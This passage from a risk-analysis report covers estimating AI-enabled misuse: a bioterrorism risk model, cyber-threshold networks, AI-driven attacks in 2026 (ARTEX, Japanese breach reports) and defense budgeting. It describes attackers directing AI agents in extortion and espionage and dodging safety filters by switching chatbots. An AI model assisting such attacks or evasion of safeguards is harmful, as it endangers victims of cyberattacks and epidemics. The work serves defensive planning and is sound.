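Righetti uses this approach to estimate the risk that one person, or a very small group, deliberately causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six parameters:

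- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

The second parameter depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked for evidence of this in records of terrorist plots and, as a check, in studies of ordinary people doing difficult things.

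| Group | Still trying after 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | at least 46% | at least 38% | at least 23% |
| 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives | at least 67% | at least 33% | at least 7% |
| People in dieting studies (as an upper limit) | 71% | 44% | |
| People with New Year's resolutions (as an upper limit) | 65% | 49% | 48% |
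| Estimate used in the model | 32% | 16% | 8% |

In the model, about 1/t of the people who put in one month of effort are still trying after t months. This share is lower than most of the figures from real plots, which seems reasonable because people who give up after a few weeks rarely leave a record. But many of the recorded plots ended in an arrest, and the people involved might otherwise have continued for longer.

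Persistence matters because beginners need time to learn. In a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters, the typical respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining those chances with the model's estimate of persistence gives

8% × 7% + 8% × 3.5% + 16% × 0.8% ≈ 1%

The first term covers people who persist for at least a year, the second those who stop between six and twelve months, and the third those who stop between three and six months. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who persist for at least a year. Even if AI guaranteed success for everyone in that group, the overall rate would be just over 8%. To raise the rate by ten percentage points, AI would also have to help people who now stop before a year.

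These figures describe whether attackers persist with one weapon, not whether they keep attacking. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, gave up on anthrax but continued to pursue mass killing by other means.

The share of people who would try is harder to estimate. Righetti compares it with the frequency of other extreme acts, including mass shootings, deliberate crashes by pilots, and plots to kill US presidents. For the presidential plots, the main text gives a rate of 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.08 per million, but an appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because there were 32 plots in almost 80 years among an average of 175 million adults.

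The appendix also gives a much lower overall rate than the model, with about one non-expert in a billion making a serious attempt in a given year. The model's rates are 30 in a billion for science graduates and 10 in a billion for people without a science degree.

### Checking the rise from 0.15% to 1%

In the main AI scenario, the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory is ten percentage points higher, and AI could also produce satisfactory plans for an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, before any new safeguards. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty, such as whether a released virus would spread, affects both estimates equally, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

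Multiplying the model's central values gives nearly the same result. An arrow shows where AI changes a value.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
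| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The three groups add up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, compared with published figures of 0.15% and 1.05%. They differ slightly because the published figures come from simulations, and the median of many simulations needn't equal the product of the central values.

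The published table mislabels the 67% and 26% as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but elsewhere in the same report they are success rates. If the label were correct, the result would be 0.18% without AI, which looks right, but 2.7% with AI, which does not.

The gap is larger for deaths. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. The 2.5 million appears to be an average, pulled up by a few enormous epidemics, while the 2,000 is the median of the simulations. Comparisons with other causes of death should use the average. If the simulated results are lognormal, as skewed estimates like these often are, the published range of 146 to 35,000 implies an average of about 9,000 deaths a year.

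About a third of the increase comes from the measured ability, which is less than the scenario's description suggests. If the only change is that 11% of science graduates succeed in the laboratory instead of 1%, the yearly chance rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from the judgments that AI would also help the other two groups and that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try if success looked easier. Both are plausible, but a laboratory trial of science graduates wouldn't test them.

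The low rate in the appendix also makes a big difference. If the rate is one in a billion for everyone without a biology PhD, and AI doubles it as before, the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.28%, roughly doubling instead of increasing sevenfold.

Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and typically estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had already read a draft with the original estimates, so their agreement only weakly confirms those estimates. The later trial with 153 novices makes the scenario's ten-point improvement unlikely for the models of mid-2025, although it tested different tasks.

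### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), proposes using risk models to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. The paper argues that many company thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. It calls for quantitative thresholds, so that people can see when a model is approaching one, and suggests Bayesian networks as a tool.

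A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a probability for every combination of its causes. For example, a network for phishing could have three facts in a chain: whether the attacker uses a capable AI, whether the message is convincing, and whether the recipient falls for it.

- 60% of attackers use a capable AI.
- A message is convincing 80% of the time with AI and 30% without.
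- A recipient falls for 10% of convincing messages and 2% of others.

Overall, 60% of messages are convincing, and recipients fall for 6.8% of all messages. That second rate would be 4.4% if no attackers used AI and 8.4% if all of them did. A regulator who considered 8% intolerable could monitor the share of attackers who use AI, since the rate reaches 8% when that share is 90%.

The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If a recipient fell for a message, the probability that its sender used AI rises from 60% to 74%, by Bayes' rule. New evidence about any one fact can likewise change the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage because attackers' use of AI changes so quickly. They cite two cases from 2025 as an example. In the earlier case, a criminal closely directed an AI agent through a series of extortion attacks. The later case, an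 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, was largely automated.

They illustrate the approach with phishing and don't propose a single definitive threshold. SaferAI's model is technically a Bayesian network too, but its simplified structure suits only forward calculation, from capabilities to losses. Given that one step succeeded, it can't reliably estimate how likely another was to have succeeded.

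### Where history enters and how much each input matters

| Model | Taken from history | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers, attempts, success rates and losses before AI | AI's effect on each of them |
| Righetti | Numbers of graduates, deaths in natural epidemics, and rates for similar acts | Laboratory success, willingness to try, the chance of an epidemic, and AI's effect |
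| Jackson and colleagues | Data on real attacks, where they exist | Links between facts that nobody has measured |

The models also differ in how much a tenfold increase in one input changes the result. In SaferAI's formula, ten times as many attackers, ten times as many attempts, or ten times the loss per success each means ten times the total loss. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so if attackers already pass a step 85% of the time, AI can raise the total by at most 18% through that step. The team saved effort by not asking experts about such steps.

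In the phishing network, raising the share of attackers with AI from 6% to 60% increases the share of successful messages only from 4.6% to 6.8%, because phishing also works without AI.

In the bioterrorism model, the increase in risk depends on which group changes. If 10% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory instead of 1%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.44%. If ten times as many biology PhDs were willing to try, it would rise to 1.25%, which is higher than in the full AI scenario. Righetti thinks the estimate of PhDs' willingness could be off by that much, since its published range extends tenfold in both directions.

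Changing two inputs together can have a much larger effect than changing either alone. In the simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only science graduates' success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

Researchers can narrow the estimate of laboratory success with more trials, but they can't run an experiment on how many people want to cause an epidemic. They have to estimate that from records of people who tried or prepared to try. Public databases miss many of these people, and Righetti suggests that governments may be able to improve the estimate with information they keep private.

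## When past rates stop holding

Even with an accurate count of past attacks and a sound risk model, an analyst can get a bad forecast if conditions have changed since those attacks. Attackers may have found a way around a defense, grown in number or acquired better tools. An effective defense can also look unnecessary because it leaves few attacks to count.

### Attackers who switch

US airports began screening every passenger with metal detectors in January 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied the effect in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks. Hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, became more common. Stronger security at American embassies similarly led to fewer attacks on the embassies but more assassinations elsewhere.

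Past rates can stop holding because of substitution, in which attackers switch to another target, method or tool when someone defends the first. Criminologists call this displacement. An analyst in 1972 who assumed past rates would continue would have predicted too many hijackings and too few kidnappings.

The detectors probably weren't the only cause of the fall in hijackings. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Havana. Terrorist groups were also growing in several countries during the 1970s, which could have increased kidnappings without anyone switching from hijacking.

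Studies of ordinary crime usually find less displacement. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, while in 27% crime also fell outside the project.

In 1980, for example, West Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, and people who steal a motorcycle on impulse rarely have a helmet with them. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, by Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Even if frustrated motorcycle thieves committed all 6,000 additional car thefts, those thefts replaced only about 6% of the 96,000 motorcycle thefts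 that disappeared.

The benefit of a defense after substitution is

net benefit = attacks stopped × (1 − s × h)

where s is the share of those attacks that attackers replace with another kind, and h is the harm of a replacement relative to the original. If a classifier stops 100 scams and the scammers carry out 40 of them with another company's model, the net benefit is 60 scams. The defense does more harm than good only if the replacements are at least 2.5 times as harmful as the originals. That seems unlikely for scams but is possible when assassinations replace hijackings.

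The share of attackers who switch probably depends on what they want and how hard it is to switch. A joyrider wants the motorcycle that happens to be there, whereas a terrorist group can get publicity from many kinds of attack. Determined misusers of AI are probably more like the terrorist group, since they can paste the same request into another chatbot within seconds.

Attackers can also keep using a tool after its maker withdraws it. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November 13 alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to break into networks, originally to test their security. Its developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub in October, after reports of misuse. Copies, modified versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.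 The alert has no earlier figure for comparison, so the removal may still have slowed the spread.

AI also shortens the time attackers need to adapt. Spies used to keep a set of hacking tools until security companies learned to recognize it, and then had to spend time and money on a new one. The Russian espionage group whose AI agents rewrote detected malware could avoid much of that work. Anthropic concludes that AI has, at least in theory, shifted the burden back to defenders. A detection rule may therefore catch fewer attacks next month than last month's count suggests.

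To allow for substitution, a company should judge a defense by its effect on all the attacks that could replace the one it blocks. For instance, after adding a classifier for scam letters, it would also look for scams on its older models and in other companies' misuse reports.

### More attackers with better tools

The number of attacks depends on how many attackers there are and how much each can do. Both seem to have grown quickly in autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the change on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were running programs like ARTEX on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. Compared with people working without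 them, these programs are faster, search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers were targeting were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The record of past attacks was therefore still a good guide to attackers' methods, but not to how often they would use them. A defender can estimate the mix of methods from a long record and the overall number of attacks from recent months.

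Some of the best figures on the rise come from Japan. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly counts of data breaches caused by unauthorized access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
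| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies filed breach reports five times as fast in October as in September, and nine times as fast as in spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that the regulator received only 1,256 reports in the previous fiscal year. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, although the regulator's table doesn't show how many.

The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. When one company handles data for another, both may report the same breach, and an attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 attack on KARTE, an online service for businesses, that exposed data from about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, the regulator would receive more reports from that attack than it did in total from April to mid-October.

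Jiji Press also reports a private survey's count of 237 breaches in November. The survey clearly counts breaches differently from the regulator, so this figure doesn't mean that the wave had passed. It does show that targets changed. Breaches at cloud services for businesses, such as email distribution, rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. So even though the methods were familiar, an old list of likely victims would have been out of date.

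The earlier Japanese rate may have been low partly because of language. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that the language barrier used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, and that AI removed it. If so, the low rate partly reflected a protection that disappeared without any change in the companies' own security. Before relying on a low rate, an analyst should ask what keeps it low and whether AI could change that.

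The United States has published less data. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on December 5, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. An executive order tells the agency to call AI "super intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The warning doesn't include the number of attacks, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

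The FBI's November alert is more informative about attackers' ability. It says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. This fits the rising risk ratings of accounts Anthropic had banned by March.

### Giving recent months more weight

When a rate is changing, an analyst can discount old data, so that each month counts for less than the one after it. If n₀ is the number of cases in the latest month, n₁ the number in the month before, and so on, then

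weighted rate = (n₀ + d × n₁ + d² × n₂ + …) / (1 + d + d² + …)

The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1. With d = 0.5, each month has half the weight of the next, so the half-life is one month. With d = 0.79, the half-life is about three months.

For the Japanese figures up to September, a half-life of one month gives

(303 + 0.5 × 235 + 0.25 × 212 + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 260

The last column below adds October, assuming that companies kept reporting at the pace of the first 16 days, or about 1,600 a month.

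| Method | Estimated monthly rate, end of September | Estimated monthly rate, mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average since April | 211 | 409 |
| Half-life of three months | 229 | 582 |
| Half-life of one month | 260 | 935 |
| Latest month only | 303 | 1,600 |

None of these methods would have predicted October. Discounting helps an analyst catch up after a change but can't foresee a sudden jump.

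A shorter half-life lets the estimate catch up faster but also makes it noisier. Over a long record, a discounted average is about as noisy as a simple average of (1 + d) / (1 − d) months. That is three months for a half-life of one month and almost nine for a half-life of three. Suppose a company sees an average of four cases of some rare misuse a month, and the true rate never changes. A simple average of the last 12 months would usually be between 2.9 and 5.1. With a half-life of one month, the estimate would usually be between 1.7 and 6.3, so the company might see a surge or a decline that hadn't happened.

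These ranges assume that cases are independent, but one attack on a cloud provider can produce hundreds of Japanese breach reports. A short half-life would then make that single attack look like a lasting trend. Counting each attack once would reduce the problem.

The right half-life also depends on what the data describe. The FBI warns that an internet address used in an attack may later belong to a harmless service, so a list of these addresses can go out of date within weeks. The risk among financial advisers with a misconduct record halved roughly every three years. In the antivirus data, attackers typically took about 800 days to move on to a new flaw, though they are probably faster now. Attackers' aims may change most slowly. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

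Giving older attacks less weight works badly for rare catastrophes, because a few extreme attacks can cause much of the total harm. If an attack's weight halves every year, one from 25 years ago would have almost none. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the number of attacks from recent data and their possible size from the full record.

### Evidence hidden by a successful defense

If a safeguard stops or deters most attackers, few incidents remain to show that it is needed. A manager who sees the low count may cut the safeguard to save money. The same count can also occur when hardly anyone wants to attack and the safeguard does nothing, as in this invented example:

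| | Many attackers, good filter | Few attackers, useless filter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year without the filter | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share the filter prevents | 99% | 0% |
| Incidents recorded with the filter | 10 | 10 |

Ten recorded incidents are equally likely in both cases, so the count provides no evidence about which is true. A manager who considered the cases equally probable beforehand should expect an average of 505 incidents a year after removing the filter, whereas one who treated the recorded count as the base rate would expect only 10.

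Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models have no recorded cyber misuse, which is a real example of this ambiguity. Removing their safeguards for that reason would be a mistake, because attackers did use the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so some of its users want this kind of help. But the comparison doesn't show how many attackers would move to the stronger models, which may also differ in price and in how long they have been available.

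Blocked requests are a better measure of demand than successful attacks, provided someone checks how many were harmless. They still leave out people who never try because they expect the model to refuse.

For minor misuse, such as spam, a company could also turn off the filter for a random 1% of accounts. If those accounts produced eight incidents in a month, removing the filter everywhere would lead to about 800, with a plausible range of about 350 to 1,600. This estimate may be too low, because spammers won't know that the filter is off for some accounts. Such an experiment would be indefensible for help with weapons. The company's own testers can instead check what the model would provide without the filter, although this doesn't show how many people would ask.

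A company has good grounds to remove a filter if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless, testers get past it easily, and turning it off for a few accounts makes no difference. Evidence of the misuse a safeguard prevents may be hidden, but that isn't a reason to keep every safeguard forever. If a quiet year always counted as proof that a filter worked, no result could ever count against it.

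### Signs of change before the damage

Some signs of a coming rise in successful attacks appear before the attacks themselves. Attackers first need a usable tool, then look for weak targets, and often fail several times before they get in. Victims may take weeks to notice and report an attack. A defender who counts only reported successes therefore learns of the rise late.

Failed attempts can reveal a change sooner than successes can because there are more of them. Suppose a company normally sees 125 attempts a week, of which 2% succeed, and the number of attempts doubles to 250. That increase is far too large to be chance, so the company could detect the change within a week. Successes would rise from an average of 2.5 a week to 5, but at the old rate about one week in nine would have five or more anyway. Detecting the change from successes alone could therefore take a month or more.

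Automated probing is often easy to recognize. The FBI lists signs such as bursts of traffic, requests to many parts of a system in quick succession, new accounts created within seconds, and rapid changes to requests that failed. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex", though attackers can change that.

Tools for sale are an earlier but less specific sign. ARTEX PRO and the illegal resale of model access both suggest that attackers are willing to pay. But legitimate security testers use such tools too, so the 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels may not all belong to attackers.

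Several signs appeared before officials recognized the autumn rise. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes the situation in September, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes it in November.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI could transform cyberattacks within months |
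| Summer | Software makers fix flaws at record rates, and AI models from several companies get into real systems during security tests |
| August | Earliest known attacks with ARTEX |
| September 22 | Still no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in fixes |
| October | Reports of breaches in Japan jump |
| November 3 | The head of the NCSC warns of an "unprecedented rise", though experts have seen no matching increase in attacks on the newly found flaws |
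| November 24 | The NCSC reports a marked rise since September |

The rise seems to have begun two to three months before the NCSC described it publicly. (Its statements are consistent, because attacks on old weaknesses could increase without matching the flood of newly found flaws.) In Japan, July's 212 reports already exceeded what random variation around the spring average of 171 would normally produce, and September's 303 far exceeded it. But the regulator didn't publish such preliminary figures until after the October jump, so other defenders couldn't use them as a warning.

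In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had also correctly forecast that AI tools were highly likely to let more people and groups break into computer systems. According to The Record, the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates.

These signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. In September, record numbers of fixes could have meant that attackers would soon find more flaws, or that software was becoming safer. To learn how reliable a sign is, defenders have to log every time it appears, including when no attack follows.

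Signs of attacks can also become unreliable. The NCSC says that current attack programs are easy to detect, but that future ones may be designed for stealth. The number of detected probes could then fall while attacks increase, so defenders should compare this count with other evidence, such as tool sales and reports from victims.

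## Dividing a defense budget between repeated and unprecedented attacks

A defender with a limited budget should spend the next dollar on the threat where it prevents the most harm, which isn't always the largest one. Suppose a company faces 100 incidents of known misuse a year, at $1 million each. It also fears an unprecedented attack that would cost $10 billion. Another $1 million of defense could cut either known misuse by 20% or the risk of the unprecedented attack by 2%. The company has gone ten years without such an attack, so its analysts consider three of the estimates of its likelihood that fit this record.

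| Attacks a year | Expected cost a year | Saved by $1 million against the unprecedented attack | Saved by $1 million against known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $500 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.3 | $3 billion | $60 million | $20 million |

At a rate of 0.05, the unprecedented attack is five times as large a threat as known misuse, but money spent against known misuse does twice as much good. At a rate of 0.3, money does more good against the unprecedented attack.

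Defenses bring diminishing returns, so the company can't divide the whole budget by comparing only the first million spent on each threat. If each further million removes the same percentage of the remaining harm, the savings from known misuse fall from $20 million to $16 million, $12.8 million, $10.2 million and $8.2 million. The savings from the unprecedented attack fall much more slowly. With $14 million to spend and a rate of 0.05, the company should put the first $4 million into known misuse and the other $10 million into the unprecedented attack. At a rate of 0.3, it should put all $14 million into the unprecedented attack.

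A company that wants the lowest average loss should use its average estimate of the rate, not the upper limit of 0.3. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, point out that under US budget rules, agencies are supposed to do the same and not plan mainly around the worst case. A company that couldn't survive a $10 billion loss has reason to be more cautious.

The 20% and 2% reductions matter as much as the rates, but the 2% is much harder to estimate because unprecedented attacks have no past incidents to count. For known misuse, a company can compare the number of incidents before and after it adds a filter. Murray and colleagues criticize current AI safety frameworks because companies measure what a model can do rather than the risk, and so can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. If the true reduction were 0.5% instead of 2%, known misuse would come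 first even at a rate of 0.3.

### Attackers who respond to the defenses

So far the example has treated attackers as if they ignored the defenses. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, compare attackers who follow a fixed pattern with attackers who look at the defenses first. They divide $675 million, the size of a US grant program in 2004, among 47 urban areas. Their main assumption is

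chance that an attack succeeds = e^(−0.01c)

where c is the amount spent on an area, in millions of dollars. The first $100 million therefore cuts the chance by 63%.

If attacks follow a fixed pattern, the government should divide its budget so that the next dollar would prevent the same amount of loss in every defended area. If attackers instead pick the best remaining target, they will strike wherever the expected loss from an attack is highest, so the government should make that loss equal across the defended areas.

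In one case, attackers with a fixed pattern strike only New York or Chicago, with equal probability. The best defense against them covers just those two cities, while the best defense against adaptive attackers covers six areas.

| Expected loss from one attack | Defend two cities | Defend six areas |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep to New York and Chicago | $7.5 million | $21 million |
| Attackers pick the best remaining target | $57 million (in San Francisco) | $21 million |

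Wrongly assuming that attackers follow a fixed pattern costs an extra $36 million, compared with about $13 million for wrongly assuming that they adapt. The government should therefore defend six areas unless it is at least 73% sure that the pattern is fixed. That threshold was as high or higher in the other main cases, but it fell to 58% when Shan and Zhuang varied the budget and below 50% in a few extreme cases. The dollar figures are illustrative because the model uses estimates of expected property loss as the damage from a single successful attack.

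A record of past attacks can be a good guide to how much an AI company should spend on defending against scammers who stick to one script, but a poor guide when the attacker is a state-sponsored group that tests the company's filters before it acts.

Attackers and defenders may also value targets differently. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes the case of a defender who is unsure which targets terrorists prefer. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) examines that case in detail and notes that the same model can compare types of attack, such as nuclear and biological, rather than locations. In this model, a defense can be too strong even if it costs nothing, because attackers may switch to another target or type of attack.

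In the invented example, the first $1 million spent against known misuse blocks 20 incidents a year. If one in 20,000 of those blocked attempts led to the unprecedented attack instead, that attack's rate would rise by 0.001 a year, adding $10 million a year in expected losses and canceling half of the benefit. The risk of such a switch comes mainly from groups that want to kill many people, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

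Bier therefore warns against concentrating on the last target struck. But defending every target usually costs more than it saves. If terrorists carry out one $10 million attack a year on any of 1,000 similar buildings, each building's expected loss is $10,000 a year. Even perfect protection at $50,000 per building would cost $50 million to prevent $10 million in damage. Bier advises protecting the few targets that attackers are most likely to choose, or making attacks in general harder or more expensive to attempt.

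When an AI company's filter drives fraudsters to a competitor, the company gets the full benefit, but the public gains very little. Companies may therefore spend too much on defenses that only move attackers elsewhere. They may also spend too little on defenses that help everyone, such as warning competitors about a new technique, because they pay for these while others get much of the benefit.

*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) shows that attackers can also respond to more defense by trying harder or giving up. Suppose a filter halves the success rate of each attempt from 2% to 1%. A scammer who spends $1 per attempt and earns $80 per success now takes in an average of 80 cents per attempt instead of $1.60, so the scammer quits. A spy who needs to get into one particular network can make twice as many attempts and have about the same chance of getting in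 as before. The filter therefore does more against the scammer than you would expect from its test results, and almost nothing against the spy.

### When nobody knows the probability

Break-even analysis avoids the need for an exact probability. The analyst calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a defense to pay for itself, then asks whether the real probability is plausibly that high:

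break-even rate = cost of the defense / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

For the invented company, the defense breaks even at $1 million / ($10 billion × 2%) = 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years. All three of the company's estimates are well above that, so the defense is worth buying if the company has $1 million to spare. But if the same money could go to defenses against known misuse, the rate has to reach 0.1 attacks a year before defending against the unprecedented attack is the better use of it. Analysts who report only the 0.005 figure make the defense look better than it is, because they compare it with doing nothing.

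Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the increase in US homeland security spending after September 11, 2001, which had reached about $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that the increase removed 45% of the original risk. It would then have been justified only if terrorists had been on course to carry out 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each like the failed 2010 car bombing in New York's Times Square had it succeeded.

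They contrast this with the Los Angeles police. If a life is valued at $7 million, the department's $1.3 billion budget pays for itself by saving about 185 lives a year. The city has around 300 homicides a year and about as many traffic deaths, so saving 185 lives seems plausible. When a harm is frequent, records like these make it easy to judge whether a defense can break even.

The Times Square result depends on the size of the attack. Mueller and Stewart's figures imply a loss of $100 million per attack. If each attack cost $10 billion, the break-even rate would be about 17 a year, and at $1 trillion it would be one every six years. They acknowledge that routinely preventing a nuclear attack on a city could justify the spending. But they argue that anyone who fears such an attack should fund the tracking of nuclear material and sting operations against smugglers, since most of the $75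 billion went to measures that would do little against a nuclear bomb. The same reasoning applies to AI. A frightening scenario justifies only the defenses that would work against it, so the danger of engineered epidemics doesn't justify spending on a better spam filter.

Mueller and Stewart's calculation covers the spending increase as a whole, so it can't show that every part was wasteful. They acknowledge that some measures may have been worth far more than they cost.

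Break-even analysis settles a spending disagreement only when all the plausible rates fall on the same side of the threshold. Analysts who disagree about whether the rate is 0.02 or 0.05 can still agree to spend the first million on defenses against known misuse. If they disagree about whether it is 0.05 or 0.3, the analysis won't settle where the money should go, but it will show them that their disagreement affects the decision.

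### Defenses that work against both

Some defenses help against both familiar and new attacks, so a company that buys them relies less on its estimate of how often unprecedented attacks occur. Suppose the hypothetical company could instead spend $1 million on faster incident response, which would cut losses from known misuse by 12% and losses from the unprecedented attack by 1.5%.

| Attacks a year | Saved by defense against known misuse | Saved by defense against the unprecedented attack | Saved by faster response |
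|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20 million | $10 million | $19.5 million |
| 0.1 | $20 million | $20 million | $27 million |
| 0.3 | $20 million | $60 million | $57 million |

Each specialized defense does better than faster response at its own task, but faster response saves the most at a rate of 0.1 and is within 5% of the best choice at the other two rates. A company that has no idea which rate is right should probably start with faster response.

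Powell includes defenses of this kind, such as intelligence and border security, which protect every site at once if they succeed. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models how to divide money between these overarching defenses and protecting individual targets. Overarching defenses are appealing when there are too many targets to protect one by one, as with the potential victims of AI misuse.

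For example, account reviewers who look for signs of harmful intent as well as known scam scripts may notice someone planning something new. Resilience also helps, because a hospital with tested backups can recover from ransomware whether the intruder used an old flaw or one that an AI agent has just found. Disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity help in both natural and deliberate epidemics, so they save lives even if no terrorist ever starts one.

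Defenses meant to work against both kinds of attack have limits. Zhuang and Bier criticize the "all-hazards" approach to emergencies, which favors measures that help in every kind of disaster, because it tends to emphasize response over prevention and doesn't account for how terrorists adapt. Fast response also helps much less when the harm is immediate or spreads on its own. For example, closing an account can stop a scam in progress but can't contain a virus that has already been released. A monitoring system trained only on past misuse may not help against new attacks, so a company should test it on unfamiliar ones before counting it as a defense against both.

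### Setting money aside to look for new threats

A company can only compare threats it has thought of and studied. The Shostack + Friends Blog warns that people who set priorities too early never go back to the threats they ignored. Known misuse also produces victims, complaints and deadlines every week, so it tends to take up whatever staff time is available. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for looking for other threats keeps the latest emergency from using it up. Staff could use that share to test models for dangers that aren't on the company's list, review a random sample of accounts that no detector flagged, and reconsider threats the company had dismissed.

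Exploration can be worth paying for even if it prevents no attack directly. Suppose the invented company thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate of the unprecedented attack is 0.05 and a 20% chance that it is 0.3. The average is 0.1, so $1 million saves an expected $20 million whichever attack the company spends it on. If the company knew the rate, it would defend against the repeated attack in the first case, saving $20 million, and the unprecedented attack in the second, saving $60 million. The average saving would be $28 million, so knowing the rate would be worth up to $8 million for this one decision. No study could establish the rate with certainty, but research showing that one of the two rates was much less likely would have some of that value.

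The cost of the reserve is the losses the money would otherwise have prevented. With a $14 million budget and a rate of 0.05, the least useful million saves about $8.3 million a year. Diverting it to exploration is worthwhile if, for example, exploration has a one in ten chance each year of finding a threat where early action saves more than $83 million. Diverting the second and third million would give up slightly more savings, so the reserve shouldn't grow without limit.

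There is little evidence on how to divide a defense budget between repeated and unprecedented attacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. Among the fixed shares tested, committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. This mildly supports committing early, but the model concerns safety research as a whole and doesn't address how to divide effort between old and new kinds of attack.

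A reserve can also turn into a permanent budget for speculation. To guard against this, a company could record how many of the threats identified by its explorers later received defense funding, and how many surprise attacks the explorers had examined and dismissed. It could also hide invented misuse among the accounts the explorers review and measure how much of it they find.

### When each kind of attack should come first

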